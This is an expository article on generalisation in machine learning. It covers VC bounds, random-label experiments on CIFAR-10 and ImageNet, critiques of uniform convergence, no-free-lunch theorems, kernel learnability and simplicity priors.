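The construction for sigmoid networks needs exact arithmetic because it stores a long string of digits in one number. In *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity*, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023) studied networks in which random noise of size σ disturbs the output of every unit. For sequences of length T, these networks need at most on the order of w log(T/σ) examples, up to smaller factors, whereas networks without noise need at least on the order of wT. Because the noise can be smaller than a computer's rounding error, they argue that logarithmic growth describes networks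 in practice more realistically.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also apply the same weights at every position. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses a simplified kind in which each attention step uses only the highest-scoring positions. With W weights, L layers and T input tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some of these transformers nearly reach that bound. Standard transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a fixed architecture of this kind grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length, and that in some cases it grows at least in proportion to the length. If the length is unlimited, the VC dimension can be infinite. *Universality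 and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) shows that transformers with a fixed number of parameters can shatter any number of sequences, provided the sequences are long enough.

### Worst case by design

A guarantee that does not depend on the target is useful because nobody knows f or D when learning begins. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report the common complaint that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic, because they must hold even for bizarre distributions that would never arise in practice. Assuming that the distribution is smooth, for example, or that the labels have little noise could give much better bounds. But such bounds could mislead if the assumption were false, and there is often no way to check it. The classical guarantee assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the predictor will later be used.

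The VC guarantee also holds for any training algorithm. It covers every function in the class at once, so it applies to whichever one the algorithm returns, even if the search stops early or does not minimise training mistakes.

The guarantee also helps a user notice a bad choice of class. If someone fits a parity function to majority using a large sample, the training error will be about 25%, and by uniform convergence the test error will be close to that. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this valuable in its own right, since a poor model will probably look poor on the training data. The training error provides the information about the target, and the VC dimension determines how far to trust it. This works only when the sample is large compared with the VC dimension, which is not the case for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

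Finally, the theory allows any class, including one built around a peculiar target. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that even a target that seems very complex is easy to learn if the class contains it and few other functions. With the parity class, the labels of 000, 100, 010 and 001 are enough to identify three-bit XOR exactly. With the threshold class, a learner can get at most six of the eight inputs right, however much data it has. Both classes have a VC dimension of 4, so the reason for choosing the parity class has to come from knowledge of the target.

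## The same network on true and random labels

Majority and three-bit XOR are small enough to check by hand. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison with image classifiers of more than a million parameters. They trained each network on the same images twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They kept the architecture, training algorithm and settings the same, so only the target function changed.

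Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For the random-label runs, the researchers gave each training image a label picked at random from the ten classes and kept it fixed throughout training. The target function in effect assigns every possible image its own random label. The training labels therefore carry no information about other images, and no learner's expected accuracy on new images can exceed 10%.

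Two of the networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The others were small versions of AlexNet and Inception, two convolutional image classifiers. The researchers also ran Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network as it trains.

| | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
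|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception's generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Networks with similar parameter counts can also generalise very differently when both are trained on true labels. The larger MLP has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits the training set equally well, but it gets only 52% of new images right, against Inception's 86%.

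Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and the researchers did not have to adjust any settings. The networks also fitted the training set when random noise replaced the photographs.

In another set of runs, each label had a probability p of being replaced by a random one. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error climbed steadily to 90% as p rose to 1. They had evidently learnt whatever pattern remained while memorising the exceptions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces this behaviour with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, so it is not peculiar to neural networks.

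The researchers repeated the main comparison on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a larger network, Inception V3. When trained on true labels, the network reached 99.53% accuracy on the training images and 59.80% on new images. When trained on random labels, it still reached 95.20% on the training images, but its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, about the 0.1% expected from guessing.

### Switching off the regularisers

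All these runs left out explicit regularisers, which are added to training to prevent overfitting. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops; weight decay penalises large weights; and dropout disables randomly chosen units at each training step. If regularisers were what kept large networks from overfitting, removing them should ruin performance on new images.

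Removing the regularisers lowered Inception's test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay to 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, it fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, and data augmentation alone brought it back up to 72.95%. All of these accuracies are far above chance.

Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

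### The argument from random labels

The argument against size as a measure of generalisation has two premises:

1. An architecture's parameter count and VC dimension are the same whatever the labels are.
2. With the same architecture, training procedure and images, the gap was 14 points for one target function and 90 for another.

It follows that neither number determines the gap, even in combination with the sample size and the training procedure.

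Suppose a bound on the generalisation gap holds for every target function and depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. The bound is then the same for true and random labels. For Inception with 50,000 images, it must be at least about 90 points to cover random labels, however the bound is proved, although the actual gap with the true labels is 14 points.

Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs but not on their actual labels, so it is also the same in both runs. Zhang and colleagues infer that it is close to its maximum of 1, because the networks fit random labels so well. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the training algorithm's result in the worst case, and it does not depend on the actual labels either. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the paper, Zhang,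 Bengio and colleagues (2021) conclude that any measure that is the same for true and random labels cannot be a good measure of generalisation.

The experiment does not contradict any theorem, because these networks, like ResNet-50, are too flexible for the VC guarantee to be informative. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees a small gap when the class is simple enough, but does not predict a large gap when it is not.

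A network needs few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d features each. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto n different points on a line. It then gives each of n hidden units a threshold just before one of the points, so that the unit outputs zero for all earlier points. The first point activates only the first unit, whose output weight can be set to produce the right label. The second point also activates the second unit, whose output weight can be set to correct the remaining error. Repeating this along the line fits every label. The networks were trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has more than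 ten times as many.

### Does training reach only part of the class?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Gradient descent might reach only a small, well-behaved part of the hypothesis class. Zhang and colleagues call the size of the reachable part the effective capacity. If the effective capacity were small, the classical theory could still explain the low test error on true labels.

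The random-label runs rule this out. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images. If training could fit only one in a million of them, a random labelling would have had a one-in-a-million chance of being fitted. But the networks fitted random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argue that a small effective class would have kept training error close to test error, so the networks would have done badly on the random training labels too.

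Effective capacity depends on a network's starting weights as well as its architecture. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) reports an experiment that trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. Those that started from weights trained on language reached 93.9% training accuracy, while those that started from scratch reached 34.2%.

A narrower version of the reply is still defensible. Training may reach one part of the class when the labels are true and a different part when they are random. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports such a difference in three types of network. With true labels, the weight matrices of the inner layers had low rank, meaning they acted on their inputs along only a few independent directions. With random labels, the rank was much higher. A measure can reflect this difference only if it is computed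 from the trained network, which makes it depend on the target.

### Margins, norms and more data

Many newer bounds do use the trained network, through its margins and norms. The margin on an image is the score the network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other. A norm measures the overall size of the weights. The bounds combine the two because a network can increase its margins just by scaling up its weights.

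*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) compares AlexNet trained on true and on random CIFAR-10 labels. The raw margins look alike, but dividing them by a quantity based on the norms of the weight matrices reveals that random labels are the harder problem. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) likewise finds much smaller normalised margins with random labels. Normalised margins can therefore distinguish a network trained on true labels from the same network trained on random ones.

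These bounds can still fail by growing as the training set grows. More training data usually lowers the test error, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall as well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this with five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every image and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but two leading bounds, including the spectrally normalised one, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by more than 60% and makes the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds have √n in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator grew faster. The problem was less severe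 when each update used a larger batch of images.

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the difficulty to uniform convergence itself. They construct learning problems on which every function that training produces has a test error near zero. Even when they require uniform convergence only of these functions, which is the smallest set possible, the best possible uniform bound on test error is near 100%.

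The paper's simplest example is a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which depend only on the label, and a great many random noise coordinates. The weights start at zero, and training adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to them. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer, and the noise contributes almost nothing because it is unrelated to the noise in the training set. On a training input, the noise matches part of the weights and contributes about 32 more towards the correct answer.

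If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input, the classifier gets the entire altered sample wrong, because the signal still contributes 4 towards the correct answer but the noise contributes 32 towards the wrong one. The noise is symmetric, so this altered sample was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every function, and these altered samples make up too large a share to exclude. The bound therefore has to cover a classifier with a test error near zero and an error of 100% on a sample.

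Nagarajan and Kolter saw something similar when they trained a neural network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network's test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. The boundary it had learnt separated the spheres well overall but was misplaced near each training point.

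These results have limits. In the linear example, the error on the altered sample is far above the test error, which is a harmless gap. The argument therefore does not apply to a bound that only limits how far test error can exceed training error, though Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques bound both directions. The results also do not rule out that uniform convergence could succeed when training includes explicit regularisation.

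*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) works around the problem by applying uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained predictor, such as the one the same method would have produced from data without label noise. It then separately bounds the difference between the two. Wilson argues that some long-established bounds, which weight functions by a preference fixed in advance, pass the random-label test and give informative figures for large networks. But Nagarajan and Kolter show that one family of these, the PAC-Bayes bounds, also fails on their examples.

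### Growing the network on one target

Two years before the random-label experiment, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reported the reverse experiment, which kept the labels fixed and varied the size of the network. It used networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling with more units. If size controlled capacity, test error should have risen, because the extra units could not improve the fit.

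One possible explanation was that larger networks could approximate the target better. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues relabelled the images with the outputs of a small trained network, so that every network of at least that size could express the target exactly. Test error still fell as networks grew beyond the size needed to reach zero training error, even when the researchers randomly changed 5% of the labels.

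Neither experiment explains why networks do well on true labels. Inception made no training errors on either set of labels, so the difference must lie in how it labels images it has not seen, and whatever determines those labels happens to suit photographs. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions of low complexity, perhaps those with a small norm. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data perfectly. But a smaller norm did not mean a lower test error. When they put MNIST images through a wavelet transform before fitting such a model, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, and the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

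## Averaging over all possible target functions

A learner that does well on photographs cannot do well on every target function. If we weight all possible target functions equally, every learner has the same average error on inputs it has not seen. We can prove this by counting for the eight three-bit inputs.

Each input can have the label 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of every input except 110 and 111, and those six labels match majority. Four target functions agree with them, one for each way of labelling the remaining two inputs. Two of the four give 110 the label 1 and two give it 0, and the same is true of 111. Here is how two learners do on the unseen inputs, one predicting 1 for both, as majority would, and the other predicting 0 for both:

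| Target's labels for 110 and 111 | Error of predicting 1, 1 | Error of predicting 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (majority) | 0% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Predicting 1, 0 or 0, 1 also gives an average of 50%. The same holds for each of the 64 ways of labelling the first six inputs. Over all 256 targets, every learner gets both unseen inputs right for 64 targets, one right for 128 and neither for 64. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives this example with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features. The threshold and parity learners also have the same average accuracy, despite their opposite results on majority and XOR.

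Suppose there are N possible inputs and k labels, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(N−m) target functions fit those labels, and for any unseen input, exactly k^(N−m−1) of them assign each label to it. Averaged over these targets, every learner's error on unseen inputs is therefore 1 − 1/k, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. For ten classes that is 90%, the same error as in the random-label experiment, whose target was in effect drawn uniformly from all possible targets.

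Wolpert (1996) and Schaffer (1994), who drew on a preprint by Wolpert, proved more general versions, now known as no-free-lunch theorems. These also cover noisy labels and inputs that are not equally likely.

The theorems apply only to error on unseen inputs. If error is measured over all eight three-bit inputs, a learner that remembers the six labels it saw has an average error of 12.5%, and one that always answers 0 has an average error of 50%. This difference becomes negligible when there are far more possible inputs than training examples. The theorems also assume that error means the fraction of wrong labels, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems can fail for other measures.

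Even cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between learners, has no advantage when error is averaged over all possible target functions. It trains each candidate on part of the sample, tests it on the rest and picks the one with the lowest error. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the highest error. Both procedures turn a sample into a predictor, so both are learners and have the same average error.

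### Kernel regression

The number of possible targets grows quickly with input length, reaching 2 to the power of 1,048,576 for 20-bit inputs. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern, so an average over them may seem irrelevant. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for kernel regression that needs only as many targets as there are possible inputs. For three-bit inputs, that means eight targets instead of 256.

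A kernel is a fixed function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts a number for a new input x by adding up its similarities to the n training inputs, each with its own weight:

f̂(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

The weights solve n linear equations, which require the prediction to equal the correct output on every training input. Adding a ridge penalty keeps the weights small, but the fit is then no longer exact. Every kernel has n fitted weights in this formula, so counting them cannot distinguish one kernel from another.

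Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression. When a network is wide enough, training moves each weight so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained by gradient descent makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. The network's depth, type of unit and scale of starting weights determine this kernel.

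### Learnability adds up to the number of examples

Two functions are orthogonal if the average of their product over the input distribution is zero. A complete orthogonal basis is a set of mutually orthogonal functions whose weighted sums include every possible function. For the three-bit inputs, the eight parity functions without the flip form such a basis when their outputs are +1 and −1. In this notation, majority is half the sum of the three single-bit functions minus half the three-bit XOR.

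Simon and colleagues define the learnability of a target f as

L(f) = average of f(x) · f̂(x),

where f is scaled so that the average of f(x)² is 1. The average covers all inputs and all training sets of size n. Learnability is 1 if the prediction is always correct and 0 if it is always zero. Test error here means the average squared difference between f̂ and f, and it is at least (1 − L)².

For kernel regression with no ridge penalty, the learnabilities of the functions in any complete orthogonal basis provably add up to n, the number of training examples, whatever the kernel. With a ridge penalty, the total is less than n.

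The simplest case has finitely many inputs and a basis in which each target is zero everywhere except at one input. If that input is in the training set, kernel regression reproduces the correct value there, so the learnability is 1. If it is not, all the training outputs are zero, so the prediction is zero everywhere and the learnability is 0. Each of the n training inputs therefore contributes 1, and the total is n. Because the predictions depend linearly on the training outputs, this total is the trace of a matrix, which is the same in every orthogonal basis.

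A deeper network or a different type of unit gives a different kernel, which can shift learnability from some targets to others, but only more training examples can raise the total learnability.

### An example with four targets

Every kernel has a basis of its own, made up of functions called eigenfunctions or modes:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′).

The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the kernel favours the mode φᵢ. Simon and colleagues estimate the learnability of each mode as

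Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the number that makes the learnabilities add up to n. Their estimate of the test error on φᵢ is

(1 − Lᵢ)² · n / (n − Σⱼ Lⱼ²).

Suppose the two-bit inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, and the training set contains two of them. The modes are a constant, the first bit, the second bit and the XOR of both bits, with outputs of +1 and −1. Kernel A has eigenvalues 9, 9, 1 and 1 for these modes, so κ is 3, because 9/12 + 9/12 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2. Kernel B has the same eigenvalues in the opposite order.

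| Target | Learnability, A | Estimated test error, A | Learnability, B | Estimated test error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| First bit | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Second bit | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| XOR | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Total | 2 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

With no data, each kernel would predict zero everywhere, which gives an error of 1. Each kernel does worse than this on two of the four targets. Under kernel A, two inputs with the same first bit are very similar, so the prediction for one takes the sign of the label seen on the other. That sign is correct for the constant and the first bit, but wrong for the second bit and XOR, because the two inputs then have opposite labels.

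The total is exactly 2 for every training set. The individual values are estimates, because the formulas replace the modes' values on the training inputs with independent Gaussian random numbers. Going through all six possible training sets gives the exact values, which for kernel A are learnabilities of 0.77 and 0.23 and test errors of 0.18 and 1.25.

Total test error, unlike total learnability, depends on the kernel. If all four eigenvalues are equal, each learnability and each test error is 0.5, so the total test error is 2. This is the lowest total any kernel can achieve here, but this kernel achieves it by predicting zero for every unseen input. It avoids large errors because it never uses one input's label to predict another's, which also means it does not generalise.

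### Tests on networks

To test the conservation law, Simon and colleagues placed ten points around a circle and used some of them for training. They trained a model on each of ten wave-like basis functions in turn, always with the same training points, and added up the ten learnabilities. The total was exactly n for kernel regression, as the theorem requires, and approximately n for wide neural networks of several depths and types of unit. The network result is experimental, because the theorem does not cover networks of finite width.

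In larger tests, including two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated learnabilities and test errors closely matched those of networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. On one artificial task, the estimates were still informative for networks only 50 units wide.

The fixed total also helps explain why some targets that are easy to describe are hard for these networks to learn. One example is the XOR of all d bits, with d odd. For a fully connected network in the infinite-width limit, the modes are the parity functions, and 2^(d−1) of them include an odd number of bits. Simon and colleagues find that the XOR of all d bits has the lowest learnability among these. Since the total is n, its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 bits, reducing the squared error to 0.25 therefore takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. A learner restricted to parity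 functions can identify the same target from 22 well-chosen examples.

### Real problems are not spread evenly

The most common objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if the sky's colour were drawn uniformly at random each day, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow. Under such a distribution, no label gives any information about another, so assuming it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

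Simon and colleagues measured how much of the target function in each of four real two-class image tasks fell on each mode of a kernel. The tasks that were easier to learn had more of their weight on modes with high eigenvalues. Kernels can differ greatly in average performance over a task distribution Q made up of such tasks.

Wolpert accepts that real problems may be far from uniformly distributed, and describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms. He argues that non-uniformity alone does not favour any particular learner, so someone who prefers one should be able to give a reason to think that it suits the actual distribution Q. He adds that all algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions Q.

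Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average only moves the uniform assumption up a level, where it is no better justified. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to all possible learning problems. They defend the weaker claim that every learner does badly on some problem where another learner does well. This claim needs no such probabilities, and it rules out a learner that is best for every target.

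### Justification relative to a class

Learning theory recommends some algorithms over others, which seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this by separating an algorithm from the hypothesis class it uses. The algorithm "choose the function with the fewest training mistakes" can turn data into predictions only after someone supplies a class. If that class has finite VC dimension, the theory guarantees that with enough data the algorithm will come close to the best function in the class. Choosing the function with the most training mistakes has no such guarantee. The first algorithm is therefore better justified for any such class, without any assumption about Q.

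This justification does not extend to the class itself. The guarantee holds for the threshold class even when the target is XOR, which the parity class suits far better. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* likewise argues that no class can have an absolute justification.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the choice of class should rest on local assumptions about the problem at hand. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A fruit seller may have good reason to expect tastiness to depend smoothly on softness without holding any view about learning problems in general. Local assumptions need support too, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this could lead to an endless regress.

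### Past problems as evidence

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that past success, the natural support for a local assumption, cannot be its ultimate justification. Their example uses arithmetic modulo 19 on the numbers 0 to 18. A learner sees that the target maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its value at 0. The function x fits these examples and predicts 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, because the product is zero at all three inputs, but it predicts 9.

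The first function belongs to the class a₁x + a₀, and the second, when multiplied out, belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has two parameters and 361 functions, so size is no reason to prefer one over the other. The second class looks contrived, and most people would say that straight lines have worked better on earlier problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting argument to whole problems to show that a record of past successes is not enough. Suppose we have seen every label in ten problems on the three-bit inputs, and all ten targets were threshold functions. There are 256 sequences of eleven targets that begin with those ten, one for each possible eleventh target. Of these, 104 end in a threshold function, the same proportion as if we had seen no problems. If all sequences of targets are equally likely, ten successes for the threshold class are no evidence that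 it will suit the next problem.

The same applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which each creature is born with a fixed function and every possible function is equally common. The creatures face a new input each day, and only those that answer correctly survive. The survivors do no better than chance on the next input. Selection can produce creatures that generalise only if some functions are more common than others from the start.

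Methods that learn a bias from many tasks can work well in practice, but they rely on new tasks resembling old ones.

### Short programs as a starting point

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards short computer programs, building on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This method predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of all possible programs. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length, and programs that predicted the earlier bits well gain weight.

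The performance guarantee for a mixture of predictors uses log loss, which for each bit is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the value that occurred. Giving every bit a probability of 50% produces a loss of 1 per bit. If a mixture gives one of its predictors a starting weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w), however long the sequence. For a predictor with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference is at most 100.

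Program length depends on the programming language and on what the program can look up. The text of *Hamlet* takes a long program to print from scratch, but only a short command if a copy is already on the computer. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to q, all the information available to whoever is making the prediction. They prove that for any sequence x and any rival predictor with code p,

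loss of Solomonoff induction − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

Here I(p : x | q) is roughly how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when someone who already has q also gets p. The constant c depends only on the reference computer. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about x that is not in q, such as next year's sports results.

A second theorem shows that a program of r bits, even with access to random numbers, can produce on average at most about r bits of information about x beyond what q provides. So if people design predictors by computable steps from the information they have, they cannot expect to invent one that does much better than Solomonoff induction.

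The guarantee for Solomonoff induction is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. On a sequence of coin tosses, Solomonoff induction does no better than chance, but the guarantee still holds because no available alternative does better either. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their method may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better.

Wolpert had criticised earlier work of this kind, including a paper by Lattimore and Hutter, for simply assuming a distribution that favours short programs. Even with that assumption, Lattimore and Hutter proved only that some learner has an average error below 50% when it has seen all but a fixed number of the inputs, a result they call "extremely weak". They also show that a preference for simplicity can fail when the training inputs are unrepresentative. Suppose the target is the first bit of a four-bit input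 and the learner sees only the eight inputs that begin with 0. The simplest function that fits is probably the constant 0, which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. The newer theorem partly avoids Wolpert's criticism because it makes no assumption about how x arises, but it only compares predictors with one another and does not guarantee a low error.

The choice of reference computer is another difficulty. Any distribution over targets can be described as a preference for short descriptions in some language, so "prefer simple functions" means little until a language is chosen. Ebtekar and colleagues respond that q can include every language available to the predictor, which makes the choice of computer matter less. But the constant c remains, and on small problems it can exceed all the other terms. Giving each of eight labels a probability of 50% gives a total loss of only 8 bits, so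 if c is larger than 8, the theorem guarantees nothing about the three-bit targets.

The theorem also fails if the loss is the number of wrong predictions. For any method that must commit to 0 or 1 at each step, there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, and both are very short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural, but they have no general bound for this kind of loss.

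No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because that would require knowing what every program eventually outputs. It is a standard for practical learners only to the extent that they approximate it. Whether neural networks also favour short descriptions has to be tested by experiment.

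## Inductive bias as a preference over functions

A learner's inductive bias can be a restriction or a preference. A restriction bias leaves some functions out of the hypothesis class. A preference bias keeps them in the class but ranks the functions, so that among those that fit the data equally well, the learner tends to pick a high-ranking one. Wilson calls a preference bias a soft inductive bias and argues that it usually works better than a restriction, because no amount of data can make up for a class that excludes the target function.

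His running example is a polynomial. Suppose a learner sees the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three, but so does the cubic y = x³ − 3x² + 3x. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the cubic gives 9. A learner restricted to straight lines has to choose the line. A learner that can use any cubic polynomial needs some other reason to choose it, and Wilson supplies one by adding a penalty to the training error:

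Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10, the penalty is 10 for the line and 1,990 for the cubic. If a fourth point turns up at (3, 9), the learner with the penalty can still switch to the cubic, whereas the one restricted to lines can't.

The penalty leaves the number of coefficients and the hypothesis class unchanged, so it does not affect any measure of the architecture's size. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, polynomials of degree 15 and penalised polynomials of degree 15 on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomials did at least as well as the others at every training set size.

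Convolution can also be a preference rather than a restriction. A dense layer can be trained with a penalty on every weight that a convolution would lack and on every difference between weights that it would share. With a strong penalty, the layer computes almost the same function as a convolution, although it still has far more weights. Wilson reports that a related method, with a soft preference for rotational symmetry, did as well as networks with built-in symmetry on molecular data, and much better on data with only approximate symmetry.

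### The probability of a function under random weights

Most neural networks have no explicit penalty that ranks functions, but they may still have an implicit ranking. We can look for one by drawing the weights at random and seeing which functions they produce. The prior of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce f.

We can work out the prior by hand for a very small network, such as a unit that takes two-bit inputs x₁x₂ and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than 0. We draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

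| Inputs with output 1 | Weights that produce this | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both negative | 1/4 |
| 10 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| 10 and 11 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| 01 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| 01 and 11 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| 01, 10 and 11 | Both positive | 1/4 |

The prior covers both kinds of bias. Two-bit inputs have 16 possible functions, and the ten missing from the table have a prior of zero, which is a restriction. Among the other six, two are twice as likely as the rest, which is a preference. The preference also depends on how we draw the weights. If each weight had a 90% chance of being positive, the last function's prior would rise from 25% to 81%, but there would still be two parameters and the hypothesis class would be the same.

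Training data turns the prior into a posterior. The rule is to discard every function that gets a training label wrong and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits the training set S,

where P(S) is the total prior of the functions that fit. Suppose the only training example is 01 with label 1. Three functions fit, with priors of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, so P(S) is 1/2 and their posteriors are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The unseen input 11 now has label 1 with probability 75%, while 10 stays at 50%.

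A learner can sample from this posterior without gradient descent by drawing random weights until a draw fits the training set. This method, called guess-and-check, takes 1/P(S) draws on average, which is two here but far too many for any practical network.

### Changing the bias without changing the size

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this framework in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* to vary a network's bias while keeping its parameter count fixed. Their targets are Boolean functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The networks have ten layers of 40 units, or about 15,000 parameters. A network can express each of these functions with some setting of its weights, so its function class shatters all 128 inputs and has a VC dimension of 128 on them.

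The two main networks differ only in the scale of their random starting weights, which is 1 in one and 8 in the other. Their units apply tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. With large weights, tanh behaves almost like a switch, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In the article's *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues show that every function becomes equally likely as depth, width and weight scale all go to infinity. Raising the scale therefore moves a network towards having no inductive bias.

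To measure a function's complexity, the researchers list its 128 outputs in order of their inputs, treating each input as a binary number. They then use a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, related to those in common file compressors, to count the distinct patterns in the resulting string. The complexity K is the average number of patterns found reading forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128, which is 7. The two constant functions have a K of 7 by definition. A function with an average of 4.5 patterns has a K of 31.5, and the most complex random strings reach about 180.

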